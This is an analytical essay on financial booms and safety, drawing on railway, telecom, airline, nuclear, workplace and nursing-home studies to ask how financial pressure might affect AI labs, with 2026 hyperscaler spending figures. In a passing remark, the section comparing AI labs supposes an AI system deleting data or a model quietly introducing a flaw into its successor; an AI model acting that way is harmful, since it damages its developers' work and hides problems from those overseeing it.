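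Britain had 2,240 miles of railway in service in 1844 and 6,890 in 1851, and trains kept using the track even though its first shareholders had lost money. Investors soon returned, and another mania in the 1860s added about as much mileage again. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, likens its opaque accounts and financial devices to those of the 2008 crisis. The resulting network was wasteful, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one.

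### American railroads and the failures of 1873 and 1893

In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, the historian Ahamed (2026) compares the scale of AI spending today with that of the American railroad boom of the 1870s, which cost 2 to 3 percent of GDP. American railroads relied much more on bonds than British ones had, and they sold many of those bonds in Europe. They owed interest on the bonds even if their trains weren't full.

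In 1873 a financial crisis led European investors to sell their American railroad bonds, and soon more were on the market than anyone wanted to buy. Jay Cooke & Company, the bank that was selling bonds for the unfinished Northern Pacific line, failed that September. Over the next few years 89 of the 364 railroads in the United States went bankrupt. Railroads began to go bankrupt again in 1893, starting with the Philadelphia and Reading. By the middle of 1894, bankrupt companies owned nearly a quarter of the country's track.

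Bankruptcy cost shareholders and bondholders a great deal of money but seldom closed a line. A court appointed a receiver, who kept the trains running while the creditors negotiated over how much interest to give up. Workers also had their wages cut, which in 1877 set off a strike that spread across much of the country.

Overbuilding hurt investors in both Britain and America, but debt made the consequences different for American companies. A British company that earned too little usually paid a smaller dividend and kept control of its affairs, while an American company in the same position could default and lose control to a court. A last gamble was harder after default because the receiver answered to the court, not the shareholders. Before default, American managers had a reason to take risks that British managers lacked, because they could lose control of the company. An AI lab would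 likewise have its best chance to gamble while it was still paying its bills.

### Brakes, signals and couplers

Myers's argument about debt overhang implies that a heavily indebted railway would neglect safety equipment, since much of the benefit would go to its creditors. Such equipment includes continuous brakes, which act on every carriage at once and, in the best designs, apply themselves if the train breaks in two; block signalling, which keeps a train out of a section of line until the train ahead has left it; and automatic couplers, which join two cars on contact so that nobody has to stand between them. Railways were slow to adopt all three, even when they were not short of money.

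In the 1870s a British royal commission compared eight kinds of brake in about seventy trial runs. The Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act of 1878 made companies report on their brakes but did not force them to fit any. On 12 June 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew divided the train and left the rear carriages on the slope. The carriages' brakes did not hold, and they rolled back into the next train, killing 80 people.

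Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a member of Parliament asked the following month whether the company used block signalling on only 23 of its 518 miles, and whether any of its engines or carriages had a brake that met official requirements. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law eleven weeks after the accident. It let the Board of Trade, a government department, order companies to adopt block signalling and continuous brakes by a set date. By then, more than forty years had passed since the financial crash of 1845 and more than twenty since another in 1866. Ordinary reluctance to pay is enough to explain so long a delay, which financial strain explains poorly.

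Trade-press figures suggest that American railroads were at least as dangerous in boom years as in lean ones. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reproduces figures that put deaths per million train miles at 0.55 in 1885, near the end of a recession, and 1.02 in 1887, when railroads were laying track at a record pace. Reporting was patchy, but the figures fit McDonald's account of the building rush after the Civil War, when safety "often took a back seat to profit and expansion".

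Freight couplers show the effects of financial strain more closely, because railways faced a legal deadline to replace them during a depression. In the early 1890s, most freight cars used a link and pin, which a trainman had to join by hand while standing between moving cars. In 1893 coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, nearly one in twenty. Inventors had tested an air brake by 1869 and an automatic coupler by 1873, and passenger trains had come to use both, but very few of the country's 1.2 million freight cars had either.

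Railroads opposed safety laws throughout the 1880s, mostly because of the cost. Estimates for new freight equipment ran from $75 million to $100 million. The first company to install automatic couplers would also have gained little, because a coupler is of little use unless the next car has a matching one, and railroads exchanged freight cars. Courts tended to hold that a brakeman had accepted the dangers of his job, which kept the railroads' injury costs low. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893, two months before that year's stock-market panic, so the depression cannot explain the opposition, and the same companies had paid for new track in 1887.

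The act required automatic couplers from the start of 1898 but let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, move the date. In December 1897 the commission allowed another two years, as shown by the Monthly Catalog's *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, an entry in a government index. The railroads' struggles after the panic may explain the extension. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) attributes the delay to them, but wrongly says they persuaded Congress to grant it. When the commission acted, railroads still employed about 10 percent fewer trainmen than in 1893, so hardship was a believable excuse.

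Two years later, railroads asked for one more year, citing the great expense. That claim was less believable by then, because the number of trainmen was back within half a percent of its 1893 level. The commission gave them seven months, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. The table gives coupling casualties per thousand trainmen, calculated from McDonald's figures.

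| Year | Trainmen employed | Injured per 1,000 | Killed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 48.7 | 1.7 |
| 1895 | 157,731 | 38.5 | 1.2 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 28.3 | 1.0 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 11.4 | 0.8 |

The work became safer during the depression, perhaps because there was less traffic and some cars already had the new couplers. Progress stalled between 1897 and 1899, while the extension was in force, and the injury rate fell by more than half once the law applied in full. If the 1901 rate had held in 1898 and 1899, about 6,400 fewer trainmen would have been injured, though this estimate is rough because other things changed as well. This pattern suggests that financial strain did harm by delaying improvements rather than by making conditions worse. The extensions lasted 31 months in all, whereas railroads went without a usable coupler for two decades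 before the law.

Aldrich argues in *Death Rode the Rails* that economics at first encouraged American companies to build cheap and dangerous lines, and only later to develop equipment that improved both productivity and safety. Air brakes, for instance, let railroads run heavier trains at higher speeds. Companies have no such incentive to adopt a safeguard that only protects other people, so its adoption depends largely on whether the authorities hold to their deadlines. The Interstate Commerce Commission had no debts of its own, yet it accepted the railroads' costs as a reason to wait. A government or a safety board could likewise give more time to an AI lab that pleads hardship, even if no creditor has any say in how the lab is run.

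### The fibre glut

A century later, telecom companies made a similar mistake about demand. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American markets to new competitors, and yearly capital spending by listed telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. They spent much of this money on fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light.

Executives at UUNET, the internet division of the phone company WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that pace it would grow more than twelvefold in a year and about 300,000-fold in five. In May 2000 one of them was still predicting growth of a million or ten million times over the next five years. Traffic was roughly doubling each year, or growing 32-fold over five years. Anyone who built for UUNET's forecast would have ended up with thousands of times more capacity than customers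 needed. Rivals who believed the forecast had to build quickly or leave the market to others.

Telecom equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised about $8 billion in such financing by 2000, which raised its sales during the boom but left it with bad loans afterwards. One borrower, Winstar, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance more money. Lucent's loans made overbuilding possible, but a supplier that lends can also halt a customer's spending within weeks by refusing further loans, as Lucent did with Winstar. Nvidia and other chipmakers have similar arrangements with AI companies today.

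By 2002 telecom companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fibre they had laid. Better equipment had added to the surplus by sending more colours of light down each strand. Prices for long-distance capacity fell by about 90 percent within a few years. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

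### How missed targets led to swaps and false accounts

Global Crossing sold other carriers the right to use part of its network for a fixed period, often more than 20 years. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company that receives $100 million for a 20-year right records $5 million of revenue a year. Global Crossing also published its own measure, Cash Revenue, which counted the whole payment at once, and a measure of earnings that did the same. Stock analysts based their targets mainly on these two figures, so the company had to sign large new deals every quarter.

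By early 2001 that was becoming difficult. Other carriers had surplus capacity too, and more and more of them would buy only if Global Crossing bought a similar amount from them. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity. Neither gains any cash, and the yearly revenue and depreciation roughly cancel out. But the sale adds $100 million to Cash Revenue, while the purchase appears separately as an investment. The House Financial Services Committee noted that this made such swaps attractive to carriers.

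According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2005 order against Global Crossing, nine swaps supplied $375 million of the $567 million in capacity sales that the company counted in the first quarter of 2001. In the second quarter, fourteen swaps supplied $516 million of another $567 million. Without them, adjusted earnings for that quarter would have been a loss of $43 million instead of a profit of $472 million. The company would have missed analysts' targets in both quarters without the swaps.

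Swaps made the underlying problem worse. Global Crossing committed to $625 million of capital spending to get its first-quarter deals. Some of the capacity it bought would not be ready for a long time, and in certain deals it had not specified which capacity it was buying. Eventually it could not afford to connect what it had bought to its own network. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Roy Olofson, a former finance executive, alleged that a slowdown in business and the need to satisfy analysts had led to accounting irregularities, which the company denied. Global Crossing later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, and the order contained no finding of fraud, according to LawFuel.

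WorldCom went further by misreporting the fees it paid other networks to carry its customers' calls. These were an everyday expense that should have been deducted from profit immediately, but its accountants recorded billions of dollars of them as capital expenditure, which spread the cost over later years and turned losses into reported profits. The company admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries in June 2002, and the total eventually reached about $11 billion. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his own shares, so a fall in their price threatened his own finances.

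Financial pressure reaches the people in charge through personal stakes like these, as in Stein's model, where managers who plan to sell shares care too much about the current price. Senior executives at Global Crossing had sold about $1.3 billion of shares, according to Information Age's *Whistleblower*. Debt added to the pressure, because both companies needed investors' confidence to keep borrowing, but the immediate pressure came from the share price.

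Both companies misreported their results, which was quicker and cheaper than improving them. Investors in an AI lab may come to judge it by the share of its research done by AI systems, much as telecom analysts judged Global Crossing by Cash Revenue. The lab could then be tempted to exaggerate its progress instead of automating faster. That would mislead investors without adding much to the danger. The possibility is a reason to be cautious about any lab's own figures on automated research.

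### How AI compares with earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI build-out will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than any earlier major American infrastructure boom. In the table, the American figures for earlier booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, and the British figure is the average of the three years Campbell and Turner report.

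| Boom | Years | Average yearly investment (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1846–1848 | 5.7% |
| American railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecom and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

This comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of the AI boom, because the railroad figure is a 26-year average that hides the peaks and the AI figure is a forecast. The forecast assumes that developers will finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and will also have spent money on projects due later. In March Van Nieuwerburgh put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year, and by September he had raised it to $10.3 trillion. Spending by American hyperscalers in 2026 is closer to 2 percent of GDP. If the money runs out halfway, the AI boom will end up closer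 in scale to the highways than to the railroads. Even so, it is already much larger than the telecom boom, which was large enough to bring down WorldCom.

The size of a boom alone is a poor guide to safety. A bigger boom can leave more firms in trouble, but the railway and telecom companies could not have rescued themselves by rushing a dangerous technology. When their assets earned too little, they merged, cut dividends and wages, put off safety equipment and disguised their accounts. A railroad that refused to fit couplers saved about $75 a car, whereas a lab that automates its research early might hope to multiply its value. The cases are therefore good evidence that builders under pressure neglect safeguards and mislead investors, but they provide almost no evidence about whether builders would rush a dangerous technology to save themselves. Railroads also harmed brakemen one at a time,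 so the harm could be counted, and that record gave campaigners for the 1893 law their strongest argument. A single accident with an advanced AI system might do most of its damage before any such record existed.

### Why track and fibre outlived their first owners

Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that investors lost money in each of the earlier busts, but society kept useful infrastructure. He warns that generative AI may not leave behind anything as useful.

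Track and fibre lasted partly because they wear out slowly and partly because later inventions made them more useful. Faster locomotives could run on existing rails once companies had strengthened them. New equipment at each end of a cable could send many times more data through fibre already in the ground. Anyone who bought a bankrupt network cheaply could therefore wait for customers and improve it at modest cost. Global Crossing came out of bankruptcy in December 2003 and went on selling capacity.

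Improvements in chips come as new chips, which compete with the old ones. An old chip may still work, but a newer model does more computing with the same electricity, and eventually the old one no longer earns enough to pay for its power. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives chips a useful life of four to six years, compared with 30 to 35 for power conversion equipment. Suppose demand arrives eight years later than the builders expected. Track that lasts 50 years and loses value evenly would still have 84 percent of its value, while chips that last five years would have none.

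Part of the AI build-out will last. Buildings and power infrastructure account for about a third of the cost of a typical campus, on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If that split holds for the whole build-out, spending on these long-lived assets comes to roughly 1.1 percent of GDP a year, about the same as electrification, and the remaining 2.5 percent goes on computing equipment. A future owner could put new chips into an old building, although rising power density may make some buildings expensive to convert.

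Because chips lose value quickly, an AI company loses more by waiting than a railroad did. But the pressure also ends sooner. An American railroad could owe interest on a bad line for decades, whereas a lab with a five-year contract for unwanted chips stops paying after five years, if it can make the payments until then.

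## Studies of financial pressure and safety in airlines, nuclear power and other industries

Histories of railways and telecom companies under financial strain rarely show what would have happened without it. Since 1990, economists have tried to find out by comparing safety records across large numbers of firms, plants and restaurants. A simple comparison would be misleading, because bad managers may both lose money and cause accidents, and accidents themselves cost money. A study is useful to the extent that it rules out both explanations.

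### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of an accident could not lower the profit figure used to explain it. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time that affected every airline.

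In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The range of uncertainty just included zero effect, but the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Permanently bad management cannot explain that result, because it would cause accidents in profitable years too.

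The link between profits and accidents seems to come from small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no clear link at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because federal inspectors watched them more closely. The accident data were too limited to prove that the link depends on airline size. Reports of incidents, hazardous events short of an accident, showed the pattern more clearly. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents.

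The study is weak evidence about debt because operating margin measures how well a business is doing before it pays any interest. When Rose added a measure of how easily airlines could cover their interest, the results made little sense, because small airlines that could cover it more easily reported more incidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, report that Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Jensen and Meckling's argument predicts this pattern, since shareholders in such a firm have little left to lose.

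### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the effect of debt using the injury logs that American employers keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They had 43,721 yearly records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, or one standard deviation, injuries per hour worked were 5.6 percent higher the following year. At the average rate of 41 injuries per 1,000 workers, that is about two more injuries per 1,000 workers. The effect is modest, but larger than existing estimates of how much an OSHA inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

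To get this figure, Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years and removed trends in its industry and state. Injuries were correlated with past debt but not future debt, so the cost of injuries was probably not driving the borrowing. Other explanations remain possible. For example, a firm might borrow to expand and then have more injuries because its new workers are inexperienced.

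Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events unrelated to safety that changed how much cash firms had. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt firms with debts about to fall due. Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses. In all three cases injuries fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. The tax holiday lowered injury rates by about 2.4 percent compared with similar workplaces, and the credit freeze raised them by about 2.8 percent. These results imply that a one-standard-deviation change in a firm's cash flow changes injury rates by between 8.4 and 11.9 percent.

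None of the three tests is strong alone. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms. Before the credit freeze, injury rates at the firms it hit hardest were already moving differently from those at other firms. The effect of the tax holiday was no longer statistically significant in one of two models when the authors compared only workplaces in the same industry. But each event affected different firms, so an alternative explanation would require three separate coincidences.

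Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury cost the firm itself $99,000, counting lost productivity and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. A firm short of money can save on training and maintenance this year and bear much of the cost of the resulting injuries later.

Lenders do not seem to prevent this. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety got worse for ordinary employees after firms broke a condition of their loans, which gives creditors a chance to intervene. It attributes the decline to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. That counts against the hope that an AI lab's lenders would make it more careful.

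Booms can also harm safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that higher world metal prices substantially raised injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines, because time spent on safety then meant losing more valuable output. Extra cash lowered injuries when the value of a mine's output did not rise. A shortage of money and a reason to hurry therefore both harm safety, and in the mines the reason to hurry mattered more. An AI lab with plenty of cash could likewise spend too little time on safety if six months of automated research were valuable enough.

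### Firms that just meet analysts' forecasts

Investors can put pressure on a firm even if it has no debt, as Stein's model predicts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for this pressure at firms whose profits met or just beat stock analysts' forecasts, since such firms are more likely than others to have strained to reach the target. The sample was 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article by the two researchers that MEC&F Expert Engineers reposted.

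OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one in 24 workers was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. The difference is about 12 percent, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 percent. Firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that just met them, which is the opposite of what one would expect if bad management were the whole explanation. Injuries were also higher where the firms had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker, which suggests less training and supervision in some cases and faster or longer work in others.

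The study's main weakness is that firms were not randomly assigned to match their forecasts. Managers who strain to hit a target may be careless about safety for other reasons.

Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News's *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets, and each 10 percent of distance from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This partly conflicts with Rose, who found more accidents when profits were low, though both may be right because the studies used different periods and measures. If Madsen's pattern holds for AI, a lab close to a milestone its investors expect would be a greater safety concern than one with no hope of reaching it.

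Investors' attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry.

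Safety improved at the plants with new owners. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced over 40 billion kilowatt hours more electricity each year. In her summary of the work, Hausman explains this by the cost of a shutdown. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a great deal of profit each day it stands idle. Utilities had less to lose because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

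The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. If Lei and Tsai are right, the case that safety improved is weaker, but their results don't suggest that it declined.

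The new owners were also earning large operating profits, so the study tests the profit motive and provides little evidence about firms that are short of money. Hausman warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because the owner would have few future profits to protect. She adds that her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, and owners would not pay the full cost of one because their liability is limited.

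### Restaurants and nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) uses the results of every restaurant inspection in Florida from 2002 to 2012. During that time, private equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Critical violations, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature, fell by about 15 percent after a buyout compared with other restaurants. The improvement was gradual, and Bernstein (2016), summarizing the paper's final version, reports that violations were down 25 percent after four years.

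Bernstein and Sheen tested whether buyers had simply chosen chains that were about to improve. Within the same chain, they compared restaurants the chain owned with those run by franchisees, independent businesses that use its name and menu. The new owners had much less control over franchisees. Critical violations fell by about 0.5 per inspection in chain-owned restaurants and by about 0.2 in franchised ones, though the smaller drop could have been due to chance. Active management by the new owners therefore seems to have caused the improvement.

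But a buyout brings new managers and new debt at the same time, and the franchisees took on neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of management and debt. Chains improved most when the partners behind the deal had experience running businesses, particularly restaurants, which suggests that better management caused most of the improvement. The debt could have helped, had no effect or reduced the gain.

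Nursing homes fared much worse. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and colleagues used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and found that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11 percent. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10 percent, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years. According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), the draft used data from 2000 to 2017 and counted deaths during a stay and in the 90 days after it.

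The researchers compared the same homes before and after a buyout. Homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. The researchers corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which home a patient enters but has no other effect on whether the patient survives. The resulting estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on that factor. In the working paper's abstract, Gupta and colleagues call the effects "nuanced", with harm to a subset of patients.

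Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both declined after buyouts, which helps explain the deaths. PESP, a group that follows the private equity industry, quotes the draft as finding that interest payments also rose by about 325 percent while cash on hand fell by about 38 percent. As with the restaurants, though, the debt came with new owners, so nobody can say how many of the deaths the debt caused.

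### When pressure lowers safety

Private equity firms bought both the restaurants and the nursing homes, so the type of owner cannot explain why the results differ. A better explanation is how much the owner loses when something goes wrong. Bernstein and Sheen found that restaurants with more critical violations got lower customer ratings. Restaurants with one standard deviation more violations were also about 15 percent more likely to close the following year. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the nursing home study, told Quartz in *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that nursing home owners, by contrast, have little financial incentive to keep patients alive.

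| Setting | Cost of harm to the owner | Outside checks | Safety under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Large and immediate, through lost output | A regulator that can shut a plant | No worse, perhaps better |
| Restaurants | Lost customers and a higher risk of closing | Surprise inspections about twice a year | Better |
| Airlines | Large, but accidents are rare | Federal inspectors, perhaps stricter with large airlines | Worse at smaller airlines |
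| Factories and other workplaces | Substantial but often delayed | Injury logs and some inspections | Worse |
| Nursing homes | Small | Care standards | Worse |

The table fits the idea that pressure does least harm where accidents are costly to the owner, quickly visible and subject to inspection. But the table covers only five settings, and one can always find some difference between them after seeing the results. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, in highly unionised industries, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

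The evidence for inspections is even stronger, because OSHA chose some of its targets at random between 2001 and 2010. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* finds that one extra inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.2 percent over the next four years at the firm's other workplaces. Inspectors had not visited those workplaces, so the firm must have acted on the warning beyond the inspected site. Still, rules and inspections are not enough by themselves. Nursing homes' compliance with care standards fell after buyouts.

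A firm also needs enough money to respond to these incentives, and it must expect to stay in business long enough to benefit. A crash is very expensive for an airline, yet among small airlines, the less profitable ones had more accidents. Injuries were also expensive for the firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's data, but those firms had more injuries when their debts rose. The owners of the nuclear plants had cash and years of profit ahead of them, unlike a company near bankruptcy.

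### How AI labs compare

Like a nuclear plant, a data centre costs a great deal to build and little to run, so leaving it idle is expensive. If unsafe use of a model regularly led to a forced stoppage, these large fixed costs would give a lab a reason to be careful. But a lab writes its own safety framework and decides for itself whether it has met the rules, so it seems to lose money from stoppages when it is careful, whereas the nuclear owners lost money from them when they were careless.

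If an AI system deletes data or wastes a month of experiments, the lab immediately loses compute and time, so it has a strong reason to prevent a repeat even when money is short. Other failures, such as a flaw that one model introduces into its successor, could stay hidden for much longer. Outsiders would also bear most of the damage from the worst accidents, and limited liability caps what the lab's owners could lose. Financial pressure is therefore more likely to weaken safeguards against rare harms to outsiders than to make a lab careless about its own equipment.

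Internal deployment makes those safeguards hard to check. A Florida inspector can visit a kitchen unannounced, but a lab uses its models on private systems, and outsiders mostly learn what it chooses to tell them. Even good records of rule-breaking might not reveal the problem. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Filer and Golbe (2003) in which indebted firms had fewer recorded safety violations. They suggest that firms short of money may cut spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. Similarly, a lab could complete every test its framework requires but give researchers less time to study the results.

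There isn't yet enough data on AI labs to repeat Rose's airline study. Her 726 yearly airline records included nearly a thousand accidents (an average of 1.35 per record), which was still too few to distinguish the effect of debt from that of low profits. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, with a few years of records and no comparable list of accidents. Counting near misses would provide more data, but they are easier to leave out of a report. Rose found almost no reported incidents on international flights, probably in part because regulators had less information about what happened abroad.

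Most of the harmful effects fall between 5 and 15 percent. If a lab had a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, a 15 percent increase would raise it to 2.3 percent. This evidence suggests that ordinary financial pressure would make a dangerous lab somewhat more dangerous but would not make a safe one reckless. A lab fighting to survive could take much greater risks, but the studies include few firms in that position. The closest match may be the airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, the only ones at which Dionne and colleagues found that debt mattered.

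## What the cloud companies' accounts show about spending and debt

Debt seems to have made airlines less safe only when they owed more than they owned. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle all own more than they owe, but most of them now spend more cash than they take in. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their combined capital expenditure at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

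Borrowing has risen with spending. Hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance lecturer Stefan Hepp. They issued about $120 billion in 2025 and had passed that figure by the middle of 2026.

### Results for the third quarter of 2026

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. The table gives results in billions of dollars for July to September 2026, or June to August for Oracle. It draws on releases from Amazon (2026), Meta (2026) and Microsoft (*FY27 Q1*), and on press reports about all five companies.

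| Company | Operating profit | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Planned spending for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28.1 | 75.9 | −42.4 (over twelve months) | 220 |
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 45.2 | Positive | About 170 |
| Meta | 13.0 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 4.7 (after tax) | 28.5 | −5.4 | 90–95 |

The five companies spent about $236 billion in one quarter, more than twice what they spent in all of 2020. Their planned spending totals $810 billion to $835 billion, although their financial years do not match exactly.

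Amazon has the biggest gap between what its operations bring in and what it spends. In the twelve months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29 percent more than a year earlier, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors, reports that the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could afford it.

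Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's operating profit rose 30 percent while its cash from operations fell 13 percent. Cash from operations fell mainly because day-to-day business tied up more money, such as in inventory and payments owed by customers. Free cash flow fell much further because capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion. Most of that spending has yet to reduce profit, since Alphabet charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter. The company raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, far more than it needed to cover the shortfall. A year earlier, it had been buying back its own shares.

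Microsoft is the only one of the five that still has positive free cash flow, and it returned $10.2 billion to its shareholders during the quarter. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. A year earlier, the share was half. A larger share of what Microsoft buys will therefore need replacing within a few years.

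Meta's operating profit fell 37 percent, mainly because of a legal settlement rather than AI. The Korean news report *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026) attributes the weak profit to a $9.89 billion settlement with American states over the protection of young users. Without that charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11 percent. Meta also spent $34.9 billion on equipment and buildings, so its free cash flow would probably have been close to zero or negative even without the settlement.

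Oracle is the most financially stretched of the cloud companies. Its capital expenditure was $28.5 billion in a quarter when its sales were $19.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Its free cash flow of −$5.4 billion implies that its operations brought in about $23 billion, which is more than its sales. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, Oracle told investors on a call that some customers were prepaying or supplying their own chips. It plans up to $95 billion in capital expenditure this financial year but expects to use no more than $70 billion of its own cash.

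None of this compute looks stranded yet. Cloud sales rose 39 percent from a year earlier at Amazon and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure. They doubled at Google Cloud (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) and more than doubled at Oracle's infrastructure business. Oracle told investors that 97.9 percent of its AI chips were in use. The companies are short of cash because they are building ahead of sales, not because their chips are idle. But Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers depend on a fairly small number of AI developers and large business customers. Some of those developers pay with investors' money, so demand could fall quickly if the investors lost confidence.

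### Meta's Hyperion campus

A company can also commit itself to decades of payments without reporting a debt. Meta did so with Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana that will draw about 2 gigawatts of power. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the deal in detail.

Meta initially owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, an investment firm specialising in private lending, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore covers about 90 percent of the project's $30 billion cost, compared with 25 percent of the funding on Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025.

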